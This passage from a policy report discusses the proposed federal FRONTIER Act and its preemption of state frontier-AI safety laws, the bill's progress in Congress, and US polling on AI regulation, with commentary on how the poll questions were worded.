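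In exchange, states could no longer impose new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reporting. The summary cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. States would keep their general laws, so people could still sue for damages. States could also still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

It is unclear how much companies need this protection. Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork. But *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have created a national standard in practice, because frontier developers operate everywhere. The second view seems more accurate for frontier safety. A company that can report an incident within 72 hours can also meet California's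 15-day deadline. The patchwork complaint is stronger for the hundreds of state bills about other uses of AI, many of which the FRONTIER Act would not affect.

The stronger argument for a federal law is that it could do things the states haven't done, such as licensing assessors and stopping a dangerous model. The law's weakness is that states couldn't fix its flaws. The new official in charge could raise the thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to the summary, which mentions no power to lower them. As training gets more efficient, a dangerous model might one day fall below 10²⁶ operations. States that noticed the problem would then have to wait for Congress to amend the law. Amodei would let states go further than federal law in most areas, so they could act without waiting.

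The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to House committees on 23 July. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Klaassen and colleagues think the Democrats' victory could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

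### What the public wants

Americans were worried about AI well before September 2026. All the polls below are of US adults, and the questions are shortened.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025, 5,023 people | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | More concerned 50%, equally both 38%, more excited 10% |
| Pew Research Center, August 2024, 5,410 people | Are you more concerned that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough 58%, too far 21% |
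| Gallup, April–May 2025, 3,128 people | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules? | Keep the rules 80%, go faster 9% |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025, 2,000 people | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | Not until it is proven safe, or never 64%; as quickly as possible 5% |
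| AP-NORC, October 2023, 1,017 people | Who has a lot of responsibility for preventing AI-made falsehoods in the 2024 election? | AI companies 63%, news media 53%, social media companies 52%, federal government 49% |

Pew's first question doesn't mention catastrophe, so someone worried only about cheating in schools would count as concerned. Gallup asks people whether they would accept slower progress without saying what they would give up, and the rules in its question cover data security as well as safety. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, includes a reassuring condition, "proven safe", in the most popular answer to its question. But people with different aims wrote these questions, and the answers lean the same way by wide margins.

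The AP-NORC poll is the only one here about who is responsible, and it concerns election falsehoods, a much smaller harm than a catastrophe. Its percentages add up to 217%, so many people gave a lot of responsibility to more than one group. Respondents blamed AI companies most, but about half also expected the federal government to act. Many wanted a good deal from both, whereas Sacks and Amodei argue as if the public had to divide responsibility between them.

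In the same 2024 Pew survey, 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. When Gallup asked who should test AI for safety, 72% chose independent experts.
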